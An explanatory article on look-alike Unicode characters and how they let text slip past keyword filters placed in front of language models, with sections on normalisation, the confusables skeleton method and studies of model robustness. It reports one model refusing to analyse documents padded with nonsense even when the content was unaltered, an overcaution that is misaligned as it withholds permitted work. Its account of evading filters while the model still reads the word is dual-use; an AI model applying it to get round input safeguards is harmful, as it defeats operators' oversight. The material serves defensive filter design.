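# Look-alike characters and language-model input filters: how substituted letters defeat text rules, and why closed lists of look-alikes leave gaps

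## Characters, look-alikes and the filters in front of language models

A look-alike character, or homoglyph, is a character that looks identical or very similar to a different character. For example, the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а are indistinguishable in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different numbers, so it treats a word spelled with one as different from the same word spelled with the other. Security researchers warned in the early 2000s that fraudsters could use this mismatch to imitate the web addresses of banks and shops. It is now also a problem for companies that put filters in front of language models, the systems behind chatbots. A filter that searches messages for a forbidden word can miss it when one letter comes from another alphabet, while the model behind the filter often still recognises the word. Many defences start from a list of known look-alikes,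 but nobody can make such a list complete.

### One shape, two numbers

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to each character of the world's writing systems. Code points are written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so the Latin small a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic one is U+0430. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* gives a total of 172,848 characters, of which 13,047 are new in that version. Unicode also records each character's script, meaning a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Greek. Several languages can share a script, as Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian share Cyrillic.

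The font, not the code point, determines what a character looks like. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a paper on errors in the text collections that linguists study, describes the steps between the stored file and the screen. A program reads a string of bits and finds the code point they stand for, the code point identifies an abstract character, and the font supplies a glyph, the drawn shape. Type designers usually draw the same glyph for Latin a and Cyrillic а, though they do not have to. The resemblance therefore arises only at the last step. Programs search and compare text by code point, and the two letters have different code points.

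Di Cristofaro shows the effect with a short sentence that contains the word "love" twice, in two different sets of letters, and some emoji. A person counts eight items, seven of them different. AntConc, a program that linguists use for such counts, counted nine items, all different, so it must have counted the two spellings of "love" as separate words. Two other programs each counted thirteen items. The emoji explain part of the surplus, since software often stores one emoji as several characters.

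Giving the two letters a single number would fix this but cause worse problems elsewhere. Unicode's primary goal, as quoted by Cover Pages (2005), is "an unambiguous encoding of the content of plain text", and a letter's shape does not reliably indicate its content. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, in *The Homograph Attack*, point out that the Russian letter р looks exactly like a Latin p but stands for the sound "r". Capitals can also look the same but have different small forms, as Latin B becomes b and Cyrillic В becomes в. If both capitals had one number, a program would have to guess a text's language before converting it to lower case. Older Russian encodings also had separate codes for the two alphabets, so Unicode had to keep them separate to preserve the distinction when old files were converted.

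### Three kinds of look-alike

Letters from other scripts cause most of the problems. Cyrillic а, с, е, о and р all look like Latin letters, and so does the Greek omicron. The Unicode Consortium's security standard gives the example of "paypal" written with U+0430, the Cyrillic а, in place of the Latin a. This is a mixed-script word, meaning that no single script contains all its characters. A word written entirely in one script can also resemble a word in another, which makes it a whole-script confusable. For example, "ѕсоре" consists entirely of Cyrillic letters but looks like the English word "scope".

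Unicode has separate code points for styled variants of letters, such as the bold and double-struck letters that mathematicians use as distinct symbols and the "fullwidth" letters that line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. It officially links each variant to the ordinary letter, so software can undo the styling with NFKC, a Unicode normalisation form that replaces such variants with plain characters. The example in paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* is a bold 𝐇 that turns into an ordinary H. Unicode has no comparable official link between Cyrillic а and Latin a, because they are different letters.

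A third kind of look-alike occurs within ordinary Latin text, such as capital I, small l and the digit 1, or capital O and zero. These are older than Unicode. Cover Pages describes a fraud that used the address paypaI.com, with a capital I at the end of the name, which anyone could type on an English keyboard. A check for foreign scripts would not flag that name. The three kinds overlap a little. The Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) can begin with the two letters l and j or with the single character U+01C9, which combines them. The Unicode Consortium classes the two spellings as look-alikes within one script, but NFKC also removes the difference between them, as it does for a styled variant.

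Invisible characters (such as the zero-width space) and encodings (such as Base64, which rewrites a whole text using 64 symbols) are different problems with different remedies.

### The path of a message

An input filter is any check on text before a language model receives it. In a simple arrangement, a keyword rule first searches the message for listed words or patterns. A guard classifier, which is a trained model, then labels the text as acceptable or not. If the message passes both checks, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the language model processes those. Real products change the order or run several checks at once, but for typed text every stage works from code points rather than glyphs.

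Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers both sorts of filter in Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a word filter for terms such as profanity and competitors' names, and content filters for categories such as hate, violence and attempts to override an application's instructions. Microsoft uses neural classification models that sort text into four categories of harm at four levels of severity, with optional models for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Microsoft says elsewhere that the same system checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. A classifier may therefore still catch a word that a keyword rule misses. But operators tend to use word lists for terms that fall outside a general classifier's categories, such as a rival's product name. If the word filter misses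 one of these, probably nothing else will stop it.

Customers of the two services can learn little about how these word lists treat look-alikes. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, as it stood in April 2026, the word filter works by "exact match" on phrases of up to three words, and a customer may list up to 10,000 items. The page does not mention Unicode, normalisation or look-alike characters. Microsoft's December 2025 instructions for block lists do not mention them either. Each item in a Microsoft list is either an exact match or a regular expression (a formula for a pattern of characters), and the limits are 10,000 terms per list and 1,000 characters per item.

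Either filter might still catch a word containing a Cyrillic letter. Both companies may clean up the text before they compare it, and "exact match" could describe a comparison made after that step. A customer who needs to know has to test the filter, preferably with a harmless word. The regular expressions offer a partial remedy. They let a customer list alternative characters for each letter of a word, but the customer has to write the list by hand and may leave out some look-alikes.

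OpenAI is more explicit about one of its tools, a check for personal data such as telephone numbers and email addresses. *Contains PII* describes how the check normalises Unicode so that fullwidth characters and zero-width spaces do not hide the data. Fullwidth characters are styled variants, which have an official mapping back to the plain character. The same page lists the detection of data in Base64 as a separate, optional feature, which fits the distinction above.

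### From domain names to free text

Around the turn of the century, internet standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets, so that a Russian news site could have a Russian address. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two doctoral students at the Technion in Israel, saw that this would also allow look-alike addresses. To prove it, they legally registered a version of microsoft.com with the Russian letters с and о, according to the page that accompanies their February 2002 article. Most people could not yet have fallen for such an address, because most browsers needed extra software to open it.

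Their article, barely two pages long, describes two measures on which later defences rely. A browser could highlight names that mix alphabets within a word, and could use "a map of identical letters" to compare a requested name with similar registered ones. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also warned that a flat ban on mixing alphabets would block useful names like CNNenEspañol.com. Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so a check by script would allow that name, though the broader concern about false alarms remains.

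By early 2005 most browsers other than Internet Explorer supported international domain names. That February Kovacs (2005), in *The state of homograph attacks*, circulated an advisory that Eric Johanson had written with help from a hacker collective called the Shmoo Group. It included a working demonstration link that appeared to lead to paypal.com, but whose first a was U+0430. Firefox 1.0, Safari 1.2.5 and Opera 7.54 all followed it to the imitation. Opera's makers replied that they had implemented the standard correctly and would change nothing, while Mozilla offered a setting that turned international names off. Opera's answer was accurate as far as it went, since the browser had opened exactly the address in the link and only the person reading it had made a mistake.

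The Unicode Consortium responded within months, publishing the first version of a technical report on security on 7 July 2005. A full standard followed, Unicode Technical Standard #39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, whose earliest release in the consortium's list of announcements is dated 16 August 2006. The standard's data now include the confusables table, a file that maps characters to the characters they resemble. Cover Pages describes a debate at the time between people who wanted to retreat to unaccented English letters and people who saw no reason to treat any characters differently, and the standard took a middle course between them.

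It did so for a limited purpose. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) deals with identifiers, which are strings such as web addresses that pick out one particular thing. It states that a machine has no difficulty telling two character sequences apart, while people may find it very hard, and that keeping a character out of identifiers does not affect its use in general text. A filter in front of a language model falls outside the standard's purpose on both counts, because it is a machine and it checks general text.

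The ideas still spread, first to program code, where a look-alike letter in a function's name can mislead a programmer who reviews it. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo traces how compilers and editors added warnings after a disclosure that covered this substitution, listed as CVE-2021-42694 in the public catalogue of software flaws. In running text, the substitution can mislead software instead of a human reader. Di Cristofaro cites research in which homoglyphs disrupt tools for detecting hate speech, and small projects now apply look-alike tables to prompts. Laravel AI Guardrails' *Prompt normalization & confusables* describes a filter that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, a step known as folding, before it searches for suspicious phrases. Its developers write that a single pattern then "catches every disguise", which can be true only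 of the disguises their software covers.

Protecting a filter from look-alike characters is a different problem from protecting a reader. A fraudulent domain name has to fool a person, so the Unicode Consortium's 2005 report defined visual spoofing by strings that people easily mistake for each other in common fonts at small sizes on a screen. This requirement limits the number of useful substitutes. But any substitution changes the code points that a keyword rule compares, so an attacker only needs the language model to still recognize the word. Language models cope with a good deal of bad spelling, so a letter that any human reader would find odd may be good enough. The defender therefore has to consider more than near-identical characters, and cannot say exactly where the set ends, because that depends on the model and the rest of the sentence.

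Some tools that work for names are also unavailable for free text. A domain registry can restrict the characters it accepts, compare each application with the names it already holds, refuse doubtful cases and hear appeals. A chatbot operator routinely receives Russian sentences, formulas and foreign surnames, and has to decide about each message at once. But a filter can work on a private copy of the message. It can replace look-alike letters far more aggressively than any registry could, check the result, and still pass the original to the model. A wrong replacement in the copy does no harm unless it produces a forbidden word.

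## Why a replaced letter defeats a keyword rule but not the model

Suppose a company blocks the word "paypal" with a keyword rule, and a message arrives in which the first a is Cyrillic. The rule misses the word because it requires an exact match. The language model behind the rule receives the same text but can recognize the word without an exact match.

### The word as bytes

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte and a letter from another script takes two to four. Latin a is the byte 61 and Cyrillic а is the pair D0 B0, as paultendo explains in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*. The word "paypal" therefore takes six bytes, 70 61 79 70 61 6C, but seven when its first a is Cyrillic, 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C.

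A program that compares the two strings starts at the left. The first bytes match but the second bytes differ, so the comparison fails even though the other five letters are the same.

Regular expressions are more flexible, but that seldom helps here. The range [a-z] covers the code points from U+0061 to U+007A, so it excludes Cyrillic а. Ignoring case doesn't help either, because Unicode pairs the Cyrillic small letter with the Cyrillic capital. A wildcard in second place would match the altered word, but whoever writes the rule would have to guess which letter someone will replace. With a wildcard in every place, the pattern would match any six characters.

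Listing the altered spellings one by one is also impractical. Cyrillic has look-alikes for both p and a, which fill four of the six places in "paypal". Each of those four places can hold either version, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 spellings, and the plain rule catches one of them. With three look-alikes per letter instead of one, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 spellings.

Other software that treats text literally has the same problem. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo gives the example of a lawyer who searches a contract for "indemnify" and misses an altered version of the word.

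### The word as tokens

The language model gets the same seven bytes, but a tokeniser groups them first. Many current tokenisers use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which can represent any text because its vocabulary begins with the 256 possible bytes. During training, an algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text, adds the combined pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several pieces.

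Zhang and Cao (2026) describe in *Delta Tokenizer* how such a tokeniser processes a new message. It first picks out special strings, such as the markers that show who is speaking, and may then normalise some characters. Next it splits the text into short pieces, such as words, numbers and punctuation. Within each piece, it merges bytes in the order it learned in training.

These merges probably reduce the ordinary word "paypal" to one or two tokens. In the altered word, D0 and B0 probably merge, because that pair is extremely common in Russian text. But a Latin p hardly ever appears next to a Cyrillic а in any language, so the tokeniser is unlikely to have a merge that joins them. The result might be the tokens p, а, yp and al, though the exact pieces vary between tokenisers. A very rare character can remain as two, three or four separate bytes.

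A few replaced letters can change most of the tokens in a text. paultendo cites a measurement by Creo and Pudasaini, who replaced 10% of the characters and found that 70% of the tokens from OpenAI's tokeniser changed. A rough calculation shows why the effect is so large. If someone replaces one letter in ten at random, a five-letter word has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact, so about 41% of such words change. If each changed word breaks into three pieces, about two thirds of all tokens are new. This also impairs trained detectors, because rare or unknown tokens replace common ones, as *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) notes.

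A tokeniser could undo the substitution when it normalises the text, but the widely used ones do not. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenisers, and ten of them, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, apply no Unicode normalisation. The tokenisers of Qwen 3 and Aya use NFC, which combines a letter and a separate accent into one character, and TokenMonster's does the reverse. Only XGLM's uses NFKC, which leaves Cyrillic а unchanged. According to paultendo, GPT-5's tokeniser does not normalise text either, and Anthropic has published no details of its tokenisers since Claude 3.

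Tokenisers don't turn every Cyrillic а into a Latin a because doing so would garble ordinary Russian, and the model could no longer write Russian correctly. The model therefore has to process the separate tokens that a word breaks into when one of its letters is replaced.

### How well models read altered words

*TokSuite* also tests how much this fragmentation matters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same design and starting values but different tokenisers. Each had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, first in ordinary spelling and then with look-alike letters from other scripts. The look-alikes reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to each model's score on the ordinary questions. The loss ranged from 3% for two of the models to 28% for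 the one with Aya's tokeniser. Even these small models still usually chose the right answer, but the differences between tokenisers are uncertain because the test had only 40 basic questions in English.

Early in 2026, paultendo tested much larger commercial models on longer documents, making more than 130 calls to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three invented documents were a software licence, a consultant's contract, and hospital discharge instructions for a heart attack patient. Of the eight types of attack paultendo counts, most replace letters, from three in a whole contract to more than half of the lowercase letters, but one adds blocks of nonsense around the text and another changes only the question put to the model.

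The hardest test was of words that reverse the meaning of a sentence. The consultant's contract said liability "shall not be limited" to the fees paid, so a model that missed the altered "not" would report the opposite. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 each read all 70 such words correctly over five runs. The hospital instructions contained "not" 28 times, and both models read every one correctly, even in a version with 54% of the lowercase letters replaced.

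The conclusion that these models read every substitution rests on those two alone. Haiku 4.5 found only 10 of 23 clauses in an unaltered contract, so its mistakes on altered text are hard to interpret. One of Sonnet's results is also less consistent than the author's summary suggests. Sonnet listed an average of 26.2 out of 30 risk terms in the unaltered contract, 22.0 after three replacements and 28.0 after twelve. The dip is probably random, since the score rose again with more replacements, but it shows how much results can vary over a handful of runs. Sonnet also refused to analyse any document with added nonsense, even when the contract itself was unaltered.

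Replacing letters breaks words into more tokens. The consultant's contract took 881 tokens in GPT-5.2's tokeniser. With 16 altered words it took 961, or five extra tokens per altered word, and with 57% of the lowercase letters replaced it took 4,567. A company that pays by the token would pay about five times as much to process the heavily altered version as the original.

Longer token sequences can also exceed a program's length limit. In a test of software that detects machine-written text, *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports that 87.3% of heavily substituted texts exceeded a 512-token limit, compared with 5.2% of clean texts. A guard classifier with a similar limit would not process the end of such a message unless the operator fed it the text in parts.

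paultendo attributes the models' success to context, since the sentence around a damaged word often allows only one sensible reading. That is probably only part of the explanation. "Shall hereby be limited" is also good legal English, so the sentence alone could not have told the models that the missing word was "not". When paultendo asked GPT-5.2 whether someone had tampered with the document, it identified all the substitutions, although it had mentioned none of them while reviewing the contract. The model must therefore have learned something about the individual characters as well, perhaps from misspelt or deliberately altered text in its training data.

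One person ran this test on documents written for it, and newer models have since replaced the ones used. It is still good evidence that a capable model can read heavily altered prose, though other experiments show that this ability depends on the task.

### Where reading fails

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied automated trading systems that use language models to read the news. For each headline, a model had to decide which of ten large American companies it concerned. The researchers then replaced letters in the company names with Cyrillic ones. FinBERT, a model specialised in financial text, failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 altered headlines to the right company. General-purpose models did better, but most of them also lost a great deal of accuracy:

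| Model | Correct matches, ordinary names | Correct matches, altered names |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% |

When only the last letter of Nvidia's name was replaced, FinBERT matched none of nine headlines from 1 August 2024, although it had matched eight of them in their ordinary spelling. Its score for how good or bad the news was, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by less than 0.1 for eight of the nine, so FinBERT could evidently still process the rest of each headline.

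paultendo argues that these results and the contract test are compatible, because finding a company's name is a matter of matching tokens, whereas understanding a contract is a matter of meaning. The type of task does seem important. A headline about shares that rise by 13% could concern any of the ten companies, so the context offers little help if the name is damaged. But paultendo also contrasts specialised models with general-purpose ones, and the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4o do not fit that contrast well.

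The instructions may have lowered the scores too. Rizvani and colleagues told the models to answer "unrecognized" if they had no confident match, so a model that suspected the right company but was unsure would count as failing. The researchers credit o3's good result to its reasoning, which let it notice and correct the Cyrillic letters. That does not explain why o3 Pro, a version of the same model that spends more computation on each answer, did so much worse.

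In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (May 2026), Alexander, Juneja and colleagues tried to write homework questions that students could not simply paste into a chatbot. Replacing letters in well-known textbook problems had little effect. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered correctly when nearly every character was different and people struggled to read the question. The chatbots also restored missing words, such as "rational" when the researchers deleted it from a question about a "nonzero rational number".

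The researchers therefore changed a detail of each familiar problem and wrote the new detail with a rare look-alike. One classic puzzle asks how to measure out water with an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones. The researchers replaced the 8 with an unusual character that looks like a 6, but Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In another problem, ChatGPT read a single look-alike of 7 as a 1, which turned the question into a standard textbook sum. When the same character appeared in four places, ChatGPT read it as π.

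The method produced a wrong answer to each of the 69 questions, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini. However, Alexander and colleagues had selected characters that the chatbots could not identify, and they kept trying until an answer was wrong. The study shows that unreadable look-alikes exist, but it does not estimate how common they are.

A plausible common cause of these failures is that a model that cannot identify a character falls back on what usually appears in that position. For an altered letter in a long word, this guess is nearly always right. A digit in a sum is much harder to recover, because the sentence would make equal sense with a different digit.

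### The two conditions for evasion

A forbidden word spelled with look-alike letters has its intended effect only if the filter misses it and the model still recognises it. If neither recognises the word, the message passes but the word does nothing, although an honest user whose text contains a stray character may get a wrong answer.

This gap is wide for an exact keyword rule. The rule for "paypal" catches one of the 16 spellings above, while a capable model can probably read all 16 in an ordinary sentence. A defender can narrow the gap by making the filter recognise more spellings, but usually cannot make the model read fewer of them without making it worse at handling other languages and typing errors.

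A defender cannot assume that a look-alike character is harmless because it is obscure. A rarer character is more likely to be missing from the defender's list, but the model is also less likely to recognize it. The digits in the homework problems fit this pattern. However, paultendo also tried fourteen look-alikes that were missing from Unicode's confusables table, and GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 still found every clause in the contracts that contained them.

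An operator also cannot tell whether a model will understand an altered word by testing that word alone, because the model may fail to recognise it in isolation and then understand it easily in a full paragraph. Average scores are not very reassuring either, since GPT-5 still matched half of the altered company names, and a sender whose first message fails can usually send another. If the operator later installs a model that is better at reading damaged text, that model will understand more of the altered words that pass through the same filter.

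## Unicode normalisation and the table of confusable characters

A keyword rule can recognise more spellings of a word if the filter first converts the message to a simpler form. Unicode provides two such conversions. Normalisation replaces variants of a letter with the letter itself, while the confusables table replaces characters with others of a similar shape. Only the table maps Cyrillic а to Latin a, but it also merges characters that a filter may need to distinguish.

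### The four normalisation forms

Unicode often allows more than one way to write the same letter. The é in "café" can be a single code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. In UTF-8 the first is the bytes C3 A9 and the second is 65 CC 81, so a keyword rule that contains one version misses the other. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because different programs produce different versions.

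Normalisation form D (NFD) splits such letters into a base letter and its accents. Form C (NFC) joins them again wherever Unicode has a combined character. The forms with a K in their names, NFKD and NFKC, do the same but also replace "compatibility" variants, which include the fullwidth and mathematical letters described earlier. The table shows what each form does to three characters:

| Form | é | Fullwidth ｉ | Cyrillic а |
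|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | one code point | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFD | e plus accent | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFKC | one code point | plain i | unchanged |
| NFKD | e plus accent | plain i | unchanged |

These results come from the data Unicode records for each character. The reference page *Unicode Character "i" U+FF49 Fullwidth Latin Small Letter I* lists a decomposition to the ordinary i, with the type "wide". Only the K forms apply decompositions that have a type label. Cyrillic а has no decomposition, so none of the four forms changes it.

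NFKC converts characters based on their identity, not their shape. The Fraktur capital ℑ looks little like an ordinary I, but NFKC turns it into one because it is the same letter in another style. If the first a in "paypal" is Cyrillic, however, NFKC leaves the word unchanged.

NFKC is still a useful first step for a filter. paultendo gives the example of "finance" written with a single character for the joined letters fi, which NFKC splits into two letters. Text copied from a PDF often contains that character, so without NFKC a rule for "finance" could miss the word in an innocent document. The same step turns x² into x2, which matters for formulas.

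NFKC keeps accents, so "café" and "cafe" stay distinct, and it also keeps capitals and zero-width spaces. A filter that should ignore any of these needs a separate step for each.

Unicode also guarantees that NFKC stays stable between versions, but it makes no such promise for the confusables table. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* notes that policy forbids changes to a character's normalisation data once a version is final, and its *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to the normalisation rules in that version. An operator can therefore store normalised text and expect a later version to produce the same result for the same characters.

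### How to compute a skeleton

The table is part of the Unicode security standard. Davis and Suignard wrote most of the standard, and Josh Hadley and Roozbeh Pournader now edit it. Version 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026, explains how to turn any string into its skeleton. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal.

Each line of the table gives a source character and its replacement, which the standard calls a prototype. The line for the Cyrillic letter с begins "0441 ; 0063", so U+0441 becomes U+0063, the Latin c. The third field is always MA, which no longer has any function, and the rest of the line is a comment. A prototype can be longer than one character, as with œ, which becomes o followed by e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

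The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete characters that Unicode classes as ignorable, such as the zero-width space and the soft hyphen.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

For text with right-to-left letters, such as Hebrew or Arabic, the full definition first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

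When the first a of "paypal" is Cyrillic, the word consists of p, U+0430, y, p, a and l. It has no accents or invisible characters, so steps 1 and 2 change nothing. Step 3 replaces U+0430 with U+0061, the Latin a, and leaves the other five letters unchanged. Step 4 also changes nothing. The resulting skeleton is "paypal" in plain Latin letters, which is also the skeleton of the ordinary spelling, so the two words are confusable.

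The first conversion to NFD matters for accented letters. The Cyrillic letter ӓ (U+04D3) looks like the German ä. NFD splits it into a Cyrillic а and a pair of dots, and the table then replaces the Cyrillic а with a Latin a. The German letter also ends up as a Latin a and a pair of dots, so the two letters have the same skeleton and the table needs no separate entry for ӓ.

A skeleton can also expose a look-alike word written entirely in one script. The standard's two examples, the Cyrillic strings "ѕсоре" and "сігсӀе", have the skeletons "scope" and "circle". The second match depends on mapping the Cyrillic г to a Latin r, although the two are easy to tell apart at a normal size. The table therefore covers some approximate resemblances as well as exact ones.

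A prototype is the character chosen to represent a group of look-alikes. It doesn't have to be Latin, since many groups contain no Latin letter. For example, Grindr's *Confusable Character Detection in Erlang* quotes a line that replaces a bold mathematical psi with the ordinary Greek psi.

Software does not always carry out every step of the skeleton procedure. codebrowser.dev's *confusable detection.rs* shows a Rust library whose skeleton function converts text to NFD, looks up prototypes and converts to NFD again, but does not delete ignorable characters or rearrange right-to-left text. A zero-width space inside "paypal" would remain in the result unless another part of the program had removed it. An operator adopting a ready-made skeleton function should test it with an invisible character as well as a Cyrillic one.

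### How a filter compares skeletons

A filter can compute the skeletons of all its blocked words in advance and store them. When a message arrives, the filter computes the skeleton of each word and looks for an exact match, so it can check a word against 10,000 stored skeletons with a single lookup. The Go library *go.mau.fi/util/confusable* has one function that compares two strings by their skeletons and another that reduces a skeleton to a fixed-length fingerprint for storage.

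The filter has to convert both the blocked words and the message. If an operator converts only the message, a test with "paypal" will still succeed, because conversion leaves that word unchanged. Many other words do change. The table replaces m with the two letters r and n, so the skeleton of "modem" is "rnodern". A rule that searches converted messages for "modem" will therefore never find it, even when the sender has typed it normally.

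Searching for a blocked word inside longer text can also produce false matches. The skeleton of "map" is "rnap", so a simple search for "nap" would report a match that begins halfway through the original "m". The filter can avoid this by comparing whole words or by recording which original character produced each part of the skeleton. A filter that masks blocked words needs that record anyway, because a skeleton can be longer than the original text.

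The table replaces the digit 0 with a capital O and the digit 1 with a small l, so a regular expression that matches telephone numbers by their digits will miss many numbers in a skeleton. An operator can instead apply such expressions to text normalised with NFKC but not mapped through the table.

Plain English messages have to go through the table too. Docs.rs' *disarm 0.10.0* describes a library whose developers deliberately left out a shortcut for ASCII text, which uses only basic English letters, digits and punctuation. The table changes some of these characters as well, turning a vertical bar into a small l and a double quotation mark into two apostrophes. Some replacements help. For example, the capital I at the end of "paypaI" becomes an l, which exposes the old domain-name trick. But the replacements also mean that a filter needs the skeletons of ordinary words, even unaltered ones.

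Comparing skeletons is different from banning every character in the table. paultendo's library, namespace-guard, rejects proposed user names that contain a non-Latin character resembling a Latin letter. That can work for a website with English user names, but a chatbot that applied the same test would reject almost every message in Russian, because the letters а, е and о are so common in the language. A filter that compares skeletons flags a Russian sentence only if one of its words matches a blocked word.

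### Words that merge by accident

"Modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern", because the table replaces each m with "rn" and leaves the final r and n of "modern" alone. A rule against "modem" would therefore also block "modern", even if it matched only whole words. "Stem" and "stern" share a skeleton in the same way, as do "com" and "corn".

Ergo, a chat server that compares nicknames to prevent impersonation, uses a modified skeleton without the m entry to reduce false matches. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, by paultendo, describes this change in a survey of software that uses the table. The survey predates version 18.0, which corrected some of the table's entries.

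The standard lets developers add or remove mappings and still claim conformance if they publish a precise list of the changes. For a filter in front of a language model, the entry that treats "m" and "rn" as look-alikes is a good candidate for removal. A hurried person may read "rn" as "m", but a model receives the two letters as code points and has to recover the intended word much as it would from a typing error. An operator with few blocked words can instead keep the entry and check for ordinary words that have the same skeletons as the blocked ones.

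The group that contains capital I, small l and the digit 1 produces other unintended matches. "AI" becomes "Al", so a rule against the abbreviation would also match the man's name, and vice versa. "Iamb" at the start of a sentence has the same skeleton as "lamb". The number 101 becomes "lOl", which matches "lol" if the filter then converts everything to lower case.

Deleting ignorable characters can also merge words. The security standard discusses two Persian words that differ only in a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that stops two letters from connecting. The word without it means "names of", and the word with it means "a letter". Step 2 deletes the non-joiner, so both words have the same skeleton and a rule against either would affect both.

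These merges matter less to a domain registry, which can have a person check doubtful matches. A warning may also be justified when two names look alike in a small font, even if both are ordinary words. But a chatbot that blocks "modern" has made a mistake, and the user may not know why the word was blocked.

### Why the groups grow too large

Some merges result from the method itself, whatever entries the table contains. The skeleton gives each character one representative, and two characters count as confusable if they have the same representative. This makes the relation transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Visual resemblance need not be transitive. A digit 1 may look like a small l in one font, and a small l like a capital I in another, even if the 1 and the I are easy to tell apart in both. The skeleton merges all three regardless of the font.

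Davis and Suignard give the example of i and the dotless ı, which is a separate letter in Turkish. The two look different on their own but the same with an acute accent, which replaces the dot on the i. The table therefore treats them as equivalent everywhere, so the Turkish words "kır" (countryside) and "kir" (dirt) share a skeleton, although any Turkish reader can tell them apart.

Transitivity also saves work. In the standard's example, the Coptic letter ⲥ and the Latin c both resemble the same Greek symbol. Once the table's maintainers have found those two resemblances, the third follows automatically. The finished table maps ⲥ directly to c, so software needs to apply each replacement only once. Applying the procedure to a skeleton a second time leaves it unchanged, although production errors broke this rule in some cases before version 7.0.

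The standard also describes measuring how close each pair of characters is. A filter could then accept 1 as a substitute for l, and l for I, without accepting 1 for I. This would require much better data and, according to the standard, far more computation. Instead of looking up a word in a list of stored skeletons, the filter would have to calculate the word's distance from the blocked words or build a more complicated index. The standard therefore keeps the simpler method, acknowledging that "in some cases the test may be overly inclusive".

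At least one developer who has worked with the table considers its oddities more serious. paultendo quotes the developer of libu8ident, a library that checks names in C and C++ programs, who calls the default list "extremely buggy" and had to make at least 7 exceptions for ASCII characters and 12 for Greek ones. An operator who adopts the table for general text will probably need exceptions too, and can find many of them by computing the skeletons of dictionary words and looking for collisions with the blocked words.

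### Why a skeleton should not replace the text

The security standard warns against having a filter convert each message to a skeleton once and use the result everywhere, though this might seem simpler. It says that skeletons are for internal comparison, and that software should "definitely not" use them to normalise identifiers.

One reason is that skeletons are often unreadable. A Russian sentence comes out in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic, because only the letters with a Latin look-alike in the table are replaced. Even in English, "modern computer" would reach the language model as "rnodern cornputer". In an example from paultendo, the user name "account10", with its 1 in a mathematical style, would become "accountlo". A system that stored the converted name would have given the user a different account.

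Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, because the standard does not guarantee that a character will keep the same prototype. If an operator stores the skeletons of blocked words and later updates the software that converts messages, the new software may produce different skeletons for some of those words. The rules for those words would then fail without an error message. Operators have to recompute the whole list after each update, and every server that shares the list must use the same version of the table.

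The warning does not rule out using a skeleton in a filter's private copy of the message, where the only damage is a false match.

### The 31 conflicts

A filter can apply both conversions, since NFKC handles styled variants and the table handles letters from other scripts. The combination makes particular sense because the people who compile the table do not give priority to styled variants. But the two conversions sometimes give different results for the same character. paultendo compared them in Unicode 16.0 and found 31 characters that the table and NFKC convert to different Latin letters or digits:

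| Characters | Number | Confusables table | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | f | s |
| Styled forms of capital I, including the Roman numeral | 16 | l | I |
| Styled forms of zero | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled forms of one | 7 | l | 1 |

The long s is an old form of s that English printers used in words such as "Congreſs". The table maps it to f because it looks like an f without the full crossbar, but NFKC treats it as an s. The other conflicts have the same cause. For example, a bold mathematical 𝐈 is a capital I but looks like a small l in many fonts.

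paultendo at first described the table's 31 entries as wrong for any system that normalises its input. Further research led to a correction. The skeleton uses NFD, which leaves styled variants alone, so these entries do take effect in software that follows the standard. They also give the right answer to the question the table addresses, which is what a character looks like. A revised version of the original article by paultendo accordingly describes the mapping from ſ to f as correct when software looks for visual resemblance without NFKC.

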